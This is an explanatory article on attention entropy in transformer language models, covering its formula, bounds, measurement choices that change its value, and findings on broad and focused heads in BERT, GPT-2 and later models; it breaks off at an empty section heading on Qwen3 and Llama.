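# How sharp or diffuse attention is in trained transformers: entropy measured across heads and layers

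## Attention weights and their entropy

Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head in a transformer spreads its weight over the tokens of an input. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can access, using non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention distribution for that token. The distribution's entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all the accessible tokens have equal weight.

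Entropy summarizes a head's attention weights in one number. BERT-base (a text model that Google released in 2018) and the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) both have 12 layers of 12 heads. On an input of 128 tokens, each of BERT's 144 heads produces 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, which is too many for anyone to read. Anyone with access to the weights can compute their entropy from an ordinary run of the model. It is harder to determine whether that number supports conclusions about what a head has learned to compute, and the answer depends first on exactly what goes into the number.

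### How a head sets its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and its form of attention, originally for machine translation. Each head has three learned matrices. Multiplying the vector of token *i* by them gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To find the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The result is a logit, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function then turns logits into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, and the head's output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

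$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, its weight is 2.7 times as large; if the gap is 7, its weight is about 1,100 times as large. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ shrinks these gaps and so makes attention less sharp. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Their heads had *d* = 64, so undivided scores would typically differ by 8 or more. They suspected that scores of that size push softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and learning stalls. Dividing by 8 brings the typical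 size of the scores back to 1.

The sums in the formula run over the visible tokens, meaning those that can receive weight from token *i*. Which tokens are visible depends on the model. In BERT (Devlin et al., 2018), every token can give weight to every token in the input. In GPT-style models, a token can give weight only to itself and to earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token, which must stay hidden. The model sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns those into zeros. In a 128-token input, every token in BERT therefore has 128 visible tokens, while in GPT-2 the tenth token has only ten. The first token in GPT-2 has only itself, so the entropy at that position is always zero.

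Newer designs also limit how far back some heads can attend. The models that Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained for *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* alternate three layers whose heads reach back at most 512 tokens with one layer whose heads cover the whole input, up to 262,144 tokens.

### Entropy, its bounds and its units

The entropy of the distribution for token *i* is

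$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

where a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing. This is Shannon's entropy from information theory, applied to weights instead of the probabilities of events. It is the average of $\ln(1/\alpha_{ij})$, with the weights themselves doing the averaging.

The lower bound of entropy is zero. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero (rounding aside), so a head with two or more visible tokens can approach this bound but not reach it. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted entropy query by query in two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They found heads whose entropy stays below 0.00001, which leaves less than a millionth of the weight for all tokens other than the top one.

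Attention entropy is at most ln *n*, where *n* is the number of visible tokens. The logarithm is concave, so the attention-weighted average of $\ln(1/\alpha_{ij})$, which is the entropy, cannot exceed the logarithm of the weighted average of $1/\alpha_{ij}$, which is *n*. Entropy reaches this bound when all the weights are equal. The bound is 6.24 for a 512-token window and 12.48 for 262,144 tokens, so raw entropies from the two kinds of layer in Tokui and colleagues' models are not on the same scale. Dividing by ln *n* gives normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1.

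As a baseline, if a head's logits are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, which is roughly what the $\sqrt{d}$ scaling is meant to produce, its entropy over many tokens is about half a nat below ln *n*. A head needs much larger gaps between logits to become focused.

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat equals about 1.44 bits. Comparing values across papers requires knowing the base, which papers do not always give.

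An entropy of $H$ nats is easier to picture as an effective support of $e^{H}$, the number of evenly weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. The examples below all have 128 visible tokens, the length of the longest input in the main early study of BERT's heads.

| Weights over 128 tokens | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Entropy (bits) | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.008 | 4.85 | 7.00 | 128 |
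| 0.1 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.1 | 4.68 | 6.76 | 108 |
| 0.5 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 3.12 | 4.49 | 22.5 |
| 0.1 on each of ten tokens | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 0.9 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 on one other | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.4 |

When one of 128 tokens has a weight of 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly, the large weight contributes 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) = 0.095 nats. The other 127 tokens have 0.1/127 each and together contribute 0.1 × ln(1270) = 0.715 nats. The sum is 0.81, and $e^{0.81}$ is about 2.2. The tail therefore holds a tenth of the weight but supplies almost nine tenths of the entropy. This distribution requires the top token's logit to be about 7 higher than each of the others.

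Effective support is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. The distribution with half its weight on one token has an effective support of 22.5, even though it has one heavy token and 127 light ones. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore call it "entropy-equivalent" support. They divided it by the number of image patches to test whether models that answer questions about tissue slides concentrate on the structure named in the question. The ratio was above 90% in every model they measured, so the weights were close to even.

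All of this describes one distribution, but a head has a separate distribution for every token of every input, so "the entropy of a head" is an average over many of them. A head is focused if its entropy is typically low on a stated set of inputs, and broad if it is typically high. The inputs have to be stated because Xu and colleagues found that the same head's entropy could stay near zero on one text and fluctuate on another.

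### Largest weight, distance and variability

Shuffling the attention weights among the tokens doesn't change their entropy, so entropy doesn't show which tokens hold the weight. It also reduces the whole shape of the distribution to one number. At least three other statistics in the literature keep some of the information that entropy drops.

The simplest is the largest weight. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a study of translation models, define the "confidence" of a head as its largest weight, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol and averaging over the tokens of a test set. A head with high confidence usually gives most of its weight to one token. Confidence and entropy overlap a good deal, and one direction of the link is exact. If no weight in a distribution exceeds *m*, then every $\ln(1/\alpha_{ij})$ is at least $\ln(1/m)$, and so is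 their average:

$$H_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln\frac{1}{\alpha_{ij}} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{m} \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = \ln\frac{1}{m}$$

When the largest weight *m* is 0.1, the entropy is at least ln 10 = 2.30 nats, a minimum reached when ten tokens each get a weight of 0.1. Weights this small occur in practice. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes BERT's high-entropy heads as typically giving at most 10% of their weight to any single word.

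High entropy does not rule out a large weight on one token. In the table, a distribution with half its weight on a single token has an entropy of 3.12 nats, well above 2.30. The largest weight does not determine the entropy either. With 128 visible tokens and a largest weight of 0.1, the entropy can be anything from 2.30 to 4.68 nats, or 10 to 108 tokens of effective support. To tell whether a head has one dominant target, it is better to look at the largest weight directly.

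Mean attention distance is about where the weight goes. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, a study of GPT-2, compute it for each head by averaging the number of tokens between *i* and *j* over all pairs in a set of sentences *x*, weighted by attention:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

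A head that gives 0.1 each to the current token and the nine before it has a mean attention distance of 4.5 and an entropy of 2.30 nats. Moving the same ten weights to the tokens 90 to 99 places back raises the mean distance to 94.5 but leaves the entropy unchanged. In real heads, entropy and mean distance are somewhat correlated, partly because a head that spreads its weight over all the tokens necessarily puts some of it far back. Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 across the heads of GPT-2, so either statistic accounts for a bit over a third of the variance in the other. But the head with the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens in sentences that average 27.7, had an entropy of only 0.41 (the distance and entropy both exclude weight on the first token of the sentence). That head attends to the earlier occurrence of a word in a repeated phrase.

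The distinction between how concentrated attention is and how far it reaches also holds for images. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, measure distance on a grid of image patches and use entropy alongside it, because a head that attends to nearby patches may concentrate on one or spread over many, and distance alone cannot separate those cases. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, report that in Qwen3, a recent family of language models from Alibaba, tokens with low normalised entropy sometimes drew on context slightly farther away than other tokens did.

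Variability is the third statistic, and it concerns change from one input to the next. Vig and Belinkov average the weight between positions *i* and *j* over all sentences, call that average $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$, and measure how far individual sentences depart from it:

$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

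The variability score lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to separate heads that attend by position from heads that respond to content. One GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token, whatever that token is, scores 0.004. A head that gives every visible token the same weight would score 0, though its entropy would be the maximum possible. A head can focus sharply on a target that changes with the text, which gives low entropy and high variability. Entropy alone does not distinguish this head from the previous-token head.

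Attention entropy is easy to confuse with predictive entropy because of the similar name. Predictive entropy is the entropy of a language model's probabilities for the next token, and it measures the model's uncertainty about that token. Li and colleagues compared the two over 97,995 tokens and found a correlation of only −0.19. A model can be quite sure of the next token while its heads attend to many tokens.

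### Where the measure came from

Attention entropy is older than the transformer. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) named and defined it in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. Their translation systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and compute a single attention distribution over the source sentence for each word they produce. Translated words tended to draw on too many source words, and they wanted a measure to show that their training method fixed this. For the English word "to", average entropy fell from 2.21 to 1.80 (from about nine source words to six, if the logarithms are natural), and for the rare word "noticing" it fell from 0.19 to 0.01. They assumed that more concentrated attention was better.

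In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether attention spread over several source words is an error or something the model needs. They compared the model's attention with alignments in which human annotators had marked the source words that each translated word corresponds to. On average, a noun corresponds to 1.1 source words and a verb to 1.2, so attention that merely copied this alignment would be about equally sharp for both. Attention was clearly more spread out for verbs than for nouns, and further from the human alignment. The system still predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, so spread-out attention did not appear to be a fault, at least for verbs.

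The two studies from 2019 applied the entropy measure to transformers, which meant computing it for 144 heads per model instead of one attention mechanism. Vig and Belinkov, who cite Ghader and Monz for the formula, asked whether heads with dispersed attention weights capture relationships between distant words. Clark and colleagues asked whether BERT's heads focus on a few words or attend broadly over many.

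## How the way of measuring changes the result

A published attention entropy value is nearly always an average over many attention distributions. Researchers differ in what they average, in what order, over which tokens, and how they correct for length, and some also change the formula. Any of these choices can change the result by a nat or more, and some can change it by as much as the difference between a focused head and a broad one.

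### Averaging before or after taking the entropy

Suppose one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B. Each has an entropy of zero, so their mean entropy is zero. Averaging the weights before computing entropy gives A and B half each, and the entropy of that distribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

Averaging the weights first never gives the lower figure. Each token contributes $-\alpha \ln \alpha$ to the entropy. The graph of this function bends downwards, so its value at the average of several weights is at least the average of its values at those weights. In the example, token A has weights of 1 and 0. The function is zero at both, but at the midpoint of 0.5 it is 0.35, and token B adds another 0.35. For *M* heads with average weights $\bar{\alpha}_j$, the gap between the two figures is

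$$H(\bar{\alpha}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h} H(\alpha^{(h)}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_j \ln\frac{\alpha^{(h)}_j}{\bar{\alpha}_j} \;\ge\; 0$$

The right-hand side measures how much the heads' attention distributions differ. It is zero when they are all the same, and it can reach ln *M* when the heads all attend to different tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads per layer, so this value can be as large as 3.47 nats. A layer whose averaged distribution has an entropy of 3.47 nats might contain 32 heads that each attend to a single, different token, or 32 heads that all spread their attention evenly over the same 32 tokens.

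At least two studies from 2026 average the attention weights over heads before computing entropy. Li and colleagues do this in one middle layer of Qwen3-8B to group the tokens in the model's answers. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, use the entropy of the averaged weights to choose between layers. They also try averaging over only half of the heads. In LLaMA-7B, this lowers the largest possible gap between the entropy of the averaged weights and the mean entropy of the heads to ln 16 = 2.77 nats, so entropies from half a layer and from a whole layer aren't quite comparable either.

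Averaging attention weights across a layer's heads before computing entropy is a reasonable way to measure how many tokens the layer draws on in total, but it shows little about any single head. The model also never computes this averaged distribution, because a layer combines its heads' outputs rather than their attention weights.

The same problem arises with averages over inputs. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn that averaging attention matrices over a batch before taking the entropy systematically overestimates it. They instead compute the entropy for each sample and token, then average. The size of the overestimate depends on the head. It is zero for a head that always attends to the previous token, because the weights are the same on every input. But a head that always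 attends to the verb would look diffuse, because the verb's position varies between sentences. If the verb fell equally often on ten positions, averaging first would give this head an entropy of 2.30 nats, even if its entropy on every sentence were zero.

### A second softmax

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, trained BERT to detect hate speech while rewarding high attention entropy. Their formula averages the weights over heads, then applies another softmax to the averages before computing the entropy. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, adopted the same procedure to study how attention entropy relates to gender bias. They say the extra softmax ensures that the values form a probability distribution, but an average of probability distributions is already a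 probability distribution.

Applying softmax a second time flattens nearly any attention distribution. Softmax exponentiates its inputs, which here are attention weights between 0 and 1, so the exponentials lie between 1 and *e*. The heaviest token can therefore have at most *e* (about 2.7) times the weight of the lightest. If all the weight starts on one of 128 tokens, that token ends up with $e/(e+127)$ = 0.021 and each of the others with 0.0077. The entropy should be zero, but the formula gives 4.844 nats, against 4.852 for perfectly even attention.

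As printed, the entropy formula in Zayed and colleagues' paper gives a value that depends almost entirely on the length of the text. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the value is between 2.95 and 3.00 nats however the heads distribute their attention, so the most focused attention possible over 128 tokens scores far higher than the most even attention over 20. Zayed and colleagues plot percentage changes in entropy as they sharpen or flatten a model's attention, but the printed formula allows a change of at most 0.16% at 128 tokens and about 1.4% at 20.

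The quantity still falls when attention weight moves from a token with less weight to one with more, so it can serve as a training signal, as Attanasio and colleagues intended. But its values are not comparable with entropies from other papers.

### Dividing by the logarithm of the length

The maximum raw entropy, ln *n*, increases with the number of input tokens, *n*. Gupta and colleagues compared a table that the model splits into 4 tokens with one that it splits into 35, for which the maximums are 1.39 and 3.56 nats. An entropy of 1.39 nats would mean perfectly even attention in the small table but fairly concentrated attention in the large one. Dividing by ln *n* gives normalised entropies of 1 for the small table and 0.39 for the large one.

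Normalised entropy also depends on length. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30 nats at any length, but its normalised entropy is 0.47 with 128 visible tokens and 0.25 with 10,000. A normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an effective support of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 11 tokens out of 128 and 100 out of 10,000. The study of pathology models used a different measure, the ratio of effective support to length, which is 0.08 for ten tokens out of 128.

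Whether entropy is normalised can reverse a finding. Li and colleagues ranked the tokens of each answer by entropy, then compared how far back the lowest fifth and the highest fifth attended. The lowest fifth reached slightly farther back when they used normalised entropy, but the highest fifth reached much farther back when they used raw entropy. The raw-entropy gap shrank a lot when they limited the comparison to the first 512 tokens of each answer. The ceiling on raw entropy rises along the answer, so ranking by raw entropy partly picks out late tokens, which have more distant text to attend to.

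The choice of *n* in the denominator also matters when texts in a batch have different lengths. Programs usually pad the shorter texts with dummy tokens that real tokens can't attend to. A head that attends evenly to the 20 real tokens of a text padded to 128 has a normalised entropy of 1 if *n* is 20, but 0.62 if *n* is 128.

### The effect of the causal mask

The rule that hides later tokens in GPT-style models is known as the causal mask. It makes the number of visible tokens grow within a single text. Consider a head that always spreads its weight evenly over everything it can see. In a BERT-style model with 128 tokens, its entropy is ln 128 = 4.85 nats at every position. In a GPT-style model it is 0 at the first token, ln 2 at the second, ln 3 at the third and so on, and the average is

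$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t=1}^{128}\ln t = \frac{\ln(128!)}{128} \approx 3.88 \text{ nats}$$

Both heads are as broad as a head can be, yet their entropies differ by almost 1 nat, which corresponds to effective supports of 128 and 48 tokens. The gap grows toward 1 nat in longer texts, because ln(*n*!)/*n* is close to ln *n* − 1 when *n* is large.

The mask has much less effect on narrower heads. In the GPT-style model, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the latest ten tokens, or over all of them when there are fewer than ten, has an average entropy of 2.24 nats, compared with 2.30 for a BERT-style head with ten equal targets. The gap between this ten-token head and the evenly spreading head is therefore 2.55 nats in the BERT-style model but only 1.64 in the GPT-style model. As a result, the GPT-style model's heads will seem less varied even if the heads in both models behave alike.

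Dividing the average entropy by ln 128 does not fix this, since the GPT-style head that spreads its attention evenly then scores 0.80 instead of 1. The entropy at each position has to be divided by its own maximum, the log of the number of tokens visible there, as Li and colleagues do. The first token is then left out, because its entropy and its maximum are both zero. In image models where every patch can attend to every other, the maximum is the same for all patches, so Santiago Toledo and Martínez can average over them and divide once at the end.

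### Which query tokens count

The query token is the token for which a head computes its weights. Some studies measure entropy for only one query token per text instead of averaging over all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, use only the last token, which they argue gathers information from the entire preceding text. This also requires less computation. At their training length of 4,096 tokens, a full attention matrix has 16.8 million entries per head, and its last row has 4,096.

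In a GPT-style model, only the last token can attend to the whole sequence. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore has an entropy of 4.85 nats when measured at the last token, but 3.88 when averaged over all 128 tokens, so the two methods differ by nearly a nat for the same head. Chen and colleagues divide the entropy by ln *n*, its maximum over *n* tokens, which corrects for the limit on how high it can go.

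Measuring entropy only at the last token gives a small and odd sample of one token per text. Many texts end in a full stop or a question mark, and a head that focuses sharply only on repeated words may well look diffuse at that position. Xu and colleagues call a head "rigid" if its entropy stays near zero throughout and "dynamic" if it changes with the text. Any query token is enough to measure a rigid head, but the last token may be a poor guide to a dynamic head's entropy elsewhere in the text.

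Other studies average over part of a text. Li and colleagues count only the tokens that the model generated. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles made of coloured grids and plotted entropy for three of them side by side. For two GPT-style models, they averaged over the query tokens in the grid to be solved, using each token's attention weights over the visible prompt. The third model has a separate encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the answer. For this model, they used only the decoder's first position, kept only its weights on the grid to be solved, and rescaled those weights to sum to one. They note in an appendix that the maximum entropies differ as a result. Rescaling also discards how much weight the grid originally received, so a head that gives the grid 1%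 of its weight can have the same entropy as one that gives it 99%.

Leaving out the first token of the text, which receives much of the attention weight in many models, is the same kind of selection. *Contribution Weights* (2026), a study of how much each token adds to a head's output, analyses that token separately from the rest.

### Rényi entropy, top-*k* weights and fixed windows

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, replace Shannon's formula with the Rényi entropy of order 2:

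$$H_2 = -\ln \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

Like Shannon entropy, $H_2 = -\ln \sum_j \alpha_j^2$ equals ln *n* when attention is spread evenly over *n* tokens. When attention is uneven, $H_2$ is lower than Shannon entropy, because squaring shrinks small weights much more than large ones and a long tail of lightly weighted tokens barely counts. Ostmeier and colleagues convert $H_2$ to $1 - e^{-H_2}$, which equals $1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2$. They use this form because, under softmax, a token's weight rises at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ when its logit rises slightly, and these rates sum to $1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2$ over all tokens. The result measures how easily a small change in the logits, such as one from a step of further training, would shift the head's attention.

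This converted score runs from 0 to just under 1 and saturates quickly as attention broadens. Attention spread evenly over 10 tokens scores 0.90, over 100 tokens 0.99, and over 1,000 tokens 0.999. Shannon entropy rises by 2.30 nats with each tenfold increase. An average of the converted score over many heads therefore reflects differences among focused heads but is barely affected by differences among broad ones.

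Li and colleagues tried two further variants as checks. Top-*k* entropy keeps the *k* largest weights, rescales them to sum to one, and takes their Shannon entropy. With *k* = 256, the maximum is 5.55 nats however long the text is. Fixed-window entropy does the same with the first 256 positions of the text, whatever their weights.

The table applies several of these formulas to two distributions over 128 tokens.

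| Measure | Half the weight on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.1 on each of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 3.12 | 2.30 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Rényi entropy of order 2 (nats) | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| $1 - e^{-H_2}$ | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the ten largest weights (nats) | 0.39 | 2.30 |
| Entropy after a second softmax (nats) | 4.851 | 4.852 |

The distribution with one heavy token is broader than the other by Shannon entropy, but clearly more focused by Rényi entropy and by the entropy of the ten largest weights. Both results are correct, and they differ because the 127 light tokens strongly affect Shannon entropy but have little effect on the other two measures. A paper that sorts heads into broad and focused may therefore classify some of them differently under another formula.

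With a fixed window, the measured entropy also depends on where the heavily weighted tokens are. If the window covers the first 64 of the 128 tokens, the distribution with one heavy token has an entropy of 2.01 nats when that token lies inside the window and 4.16 nats when it lies outside. In Li and colleagues' experiments, answers could run to 8,192 tokens, so for most of a long answer the first 256 positions exclude all the recent text.

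Li and colleagues found that their low-entropy tokens stayed clearly more concentrated than their high-entropy tokens under every variant they tried. This is reassuring, but concentration is close to what all the variants measure. Their finding about distance, which no entropy formula measures directly, did change.

### The choice of texts

The length of a text affects entropy regardless of its content. Ostmeier and colleagues average their score over whole questions. For one of their models, questions average 26 tokens in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 1,243 in HotpotQA, where each question comes with passages to read. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens it can attend to would average 2.36 nats on a 26-token question and 6.13 nats on a 1,243-token question. Its converted Rényi scores would be 0.85 and 0.99.

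The content of the text affects entropy more in some heads than in others. Across 11 tasks, Chen and colleagues found some heads in Qwen3-0.6B with consistently high entropy and others with consistently low entropy. They were looking for consistent heads, so their result doesn't rule out heads whose entropy varies with the input. A label such as "broad head" is more reliable when it is based on several kinds of text.

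### What makes two figures comparable

Hardly any two of the recent studies measure the same thing:

| Study | Averages weights over heads first | Measure | Query tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attanasio and colleagues | Yes, then a second softmax | Shannon, raw | All except padding |
| Zayed and colleagues | Yes, then a second softmax | Shannon, raw, summed over layers | All except padding |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Shannon, divided by ln of visible tokens | Generated tokens |
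| Sakai and colleagues | Yes | Shannon, raw | Current token |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Shannon, divided by ln *n* | Last token |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Shannon, divided by ln *n* | All |
| Santiago Toledo and Martínez | No | Shannon, divided by ln of patches | All image patches |
| Nishat and colleagues | No | Shannon, raw | Grid to be solved, or first decoder position |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | No | $1 - e^{-H_2}$ | All in the question, reasoning or answer |

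For a reader to compare two figures, both papers have to state:

- the formula, including the base of the logarithm and any division by ln *n*, with what *n* counts;
- which tokens could receive weight, which of them the authors left out, and whether they rescaled the remaining weights;
- which query tokens they used;
- whether they averaged weights or entropies, and over what (heads, tokens, inputs or layers);
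- the texts and their lengths.

Some differences in measurement are easy to correct afterwards. Multiplying bits by 0.693 gives nats, and a normalised entropy can be converted back to a raw one if *n* is known and is the same for every query token. But if a paper averaged the attention weights over heads before computing entropy, its figure is only an upper limit on the mean entropy of the heads, and finding that mean requires running the model again.

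## Broad and focused heads in BERT, GPT-2 and later models

Entropy measurements in 2019 showed that BERT and GPT-2 both had very broad heads in their lowest layers, along with heads that put most of their weight on one token. Both models are small and dated by 2026 standards. Newer measurements on Qwen3 show consistently broad heads in roughly the same layers, but work on recent models also raises questions that the early studies did not address, such as whether a head stays broad or focused from one text to the next and why two separate models should have similar heads.

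### Broad heads in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment was two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in total, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. This is the format used in BERT's training, but they left out the step of hiding some words for the model to guess. They then averaged the entropy of each of the 144 heads over the segments.

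Some heads were very broad, especially in the lower layers and most of all in the first. These are the heads that typically give no word more than 10% of their weight. Clark and colleagues describe their output as roughly a "bag of vectors". The name echoes the "bag of words", a way of representing a text that keeps its words and throws away their order. When a head's weights are exactly even, its output for token *i* is

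$$o_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

which does not depend on *i*. Every token gets the same average, and the average stays the same if the value vectors change places. Some information about word order can still get through, because BERT adds a position signal to each token's vector before the first layer. But the head no longer picks anything out.

A 10% limit is too weak to guarantee this. A head could still be quite selective, giving 0.1 to each of ten nouns and nothing to the other 118 tokens, with a different ten for each query token. The bag-of-vectors reading holds only if the entropy is close to ln *n*, which is 4.85 nats for a full segment.

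Clark and colleagues also measured the entropy of attention from the classification token alone. In most layers it was close to the average over all tokens, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, which is 80% of the maximum for 128 tokens and corresponds to an effective support of 49. One of BERT's two training tasks is to predict whether the second passage really follows the first, and the prediction is made from the classification token's final vector. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is why the token's vector combines information from the whole input in the last layer. The high entropy is consistent with this, but equal attention to 49 tokens and none to the other 79 would give the same value.

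### Heads with one main target

Nine of BERT's heads attend mostly by position. Four, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give more than half of their weight on average to the previous token. The other five, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, give more than half to the next token. This threshold is a fairly loose standard of focus, since a head that gives half its weight to one neighbour and spreads the rest evenly over a full segment still has an entropy of 3.12 nats.

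In other heads, attention follows grammatical relations between words. To find these heads, Clark and colleagues used Wall Street Journal sentences in which annotators had marked the relations. For each word, they took the other word to which a head gave the most weight as that head's prediction, ignoring the classification and separator tokens. They compared each head with a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the best distance for each relation.

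| Relation (from → to) | Layer and head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle → verb | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner → noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object → verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary → verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive → noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition → its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifier → noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

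The results for determiners and direct objects are impressive because BERT was trained without grammatical labels. Choosing the best of 144 heads after the fact gives the heads an advantage over the rule, which could easily explain the 0.2-point gap for noun modifiers but not the gaps of more than 40 points. No single head does well across all relations. The best one finds the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the rule.

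Another head, 5-4, links mentions of the same person or thing. It picks a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word and 69% for a small system of hand-written rules.

These accuracies are a poor measure of entropy because they depend only on which word gets the most weight. A head that gives 0.1 to the correct verb and 0.09 to each of ten other words scores a hit with an entropy of 2.40 nats. A head that gives the same verb 0.99 also scores a hit, but its entropy is close to zero. So a head can match a grammatical relation well without being sharply focused. A head can also put nearly all its weight on one token for reasons unrelated to grammar. In head 8-10, for example, most words that are not nouns attend to the separator.

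### Focused and local heads in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov studied GPT-2 small with sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not in the model's training data. They sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles and used 10,000 of the sentences for their statistics. No head in GPT-2 attends to the next token, because the causal mask hides it.

Before computing entropy, they removed the weight on the first token of the sentence, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and skipped any query token that gave the first token more than 90% of its weight. If a head at the 28th token gives 89% of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 27, the entropy of the full distribution is 0.71 nats, but after the removal and rescaling it is ln 27 = 3.30 nats. The same head would count as focused or broad depending on whether a study included the first token.

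With this method, many heads in layers 0 and 1 (the first two, in Vig and Belinkov's numbering) had high entropy. One head in layer 0 spreads its weight roughly evenly over all the earlier tokens, which in a GPT-style model makes its output a running average of the text so far. Another head in the same layer attends mainly to the current token, so focused heads occur even in the layers with the most high-entropy heads.

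A focused head can attend to distant tokens. The head that attends to repeated phrases (layer 5, head 1) has an entropy of 0.41, which corresponds to an effective support of about 1.5 tokens if the logarithm is natural, yet it has the longest mean attention distance, 14.2 tokens. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the visible tokens of a 28-token sentence has a mean distance of less than 7. A broad head's average has to include nearby tokens, which keeps its mean distance down, while a focused head can put all its weight on one distant word.

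Layer 4, head 11 is focused and local, with most of its weight on the previous token. It also has the highest score of any head, 42%, on Vig and Belinkov's grammar measure, which is the share of a head's weight that connects grammatically related words. But any two adjacent tokens in these sentences have a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so the head's score comes from position alone. The particle head in BERT is a milder case of the same problem, since always guessing the previous word already reaches 91.4%.

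Vig and Belinkov also looked for more specialized heads. For each head, they ranked sentences by the largest attention weight between any two tokens and read the top ones. In the top sentences for layer 10, head 10, letters in an acronym attend to the words the acronym stands for. In layer 11, head 2 connects commas to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia", and head 10 connects the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun. All three patterns would help the model predict the next token. However, the ranking selects the sentences where each head's attention is sharpest, so it doesn't show how sharp that attention is in ordinary text. Most heads also had several kinds of pattern among their top sentences.

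### Head-by-head maps of Qwen3 and Llama

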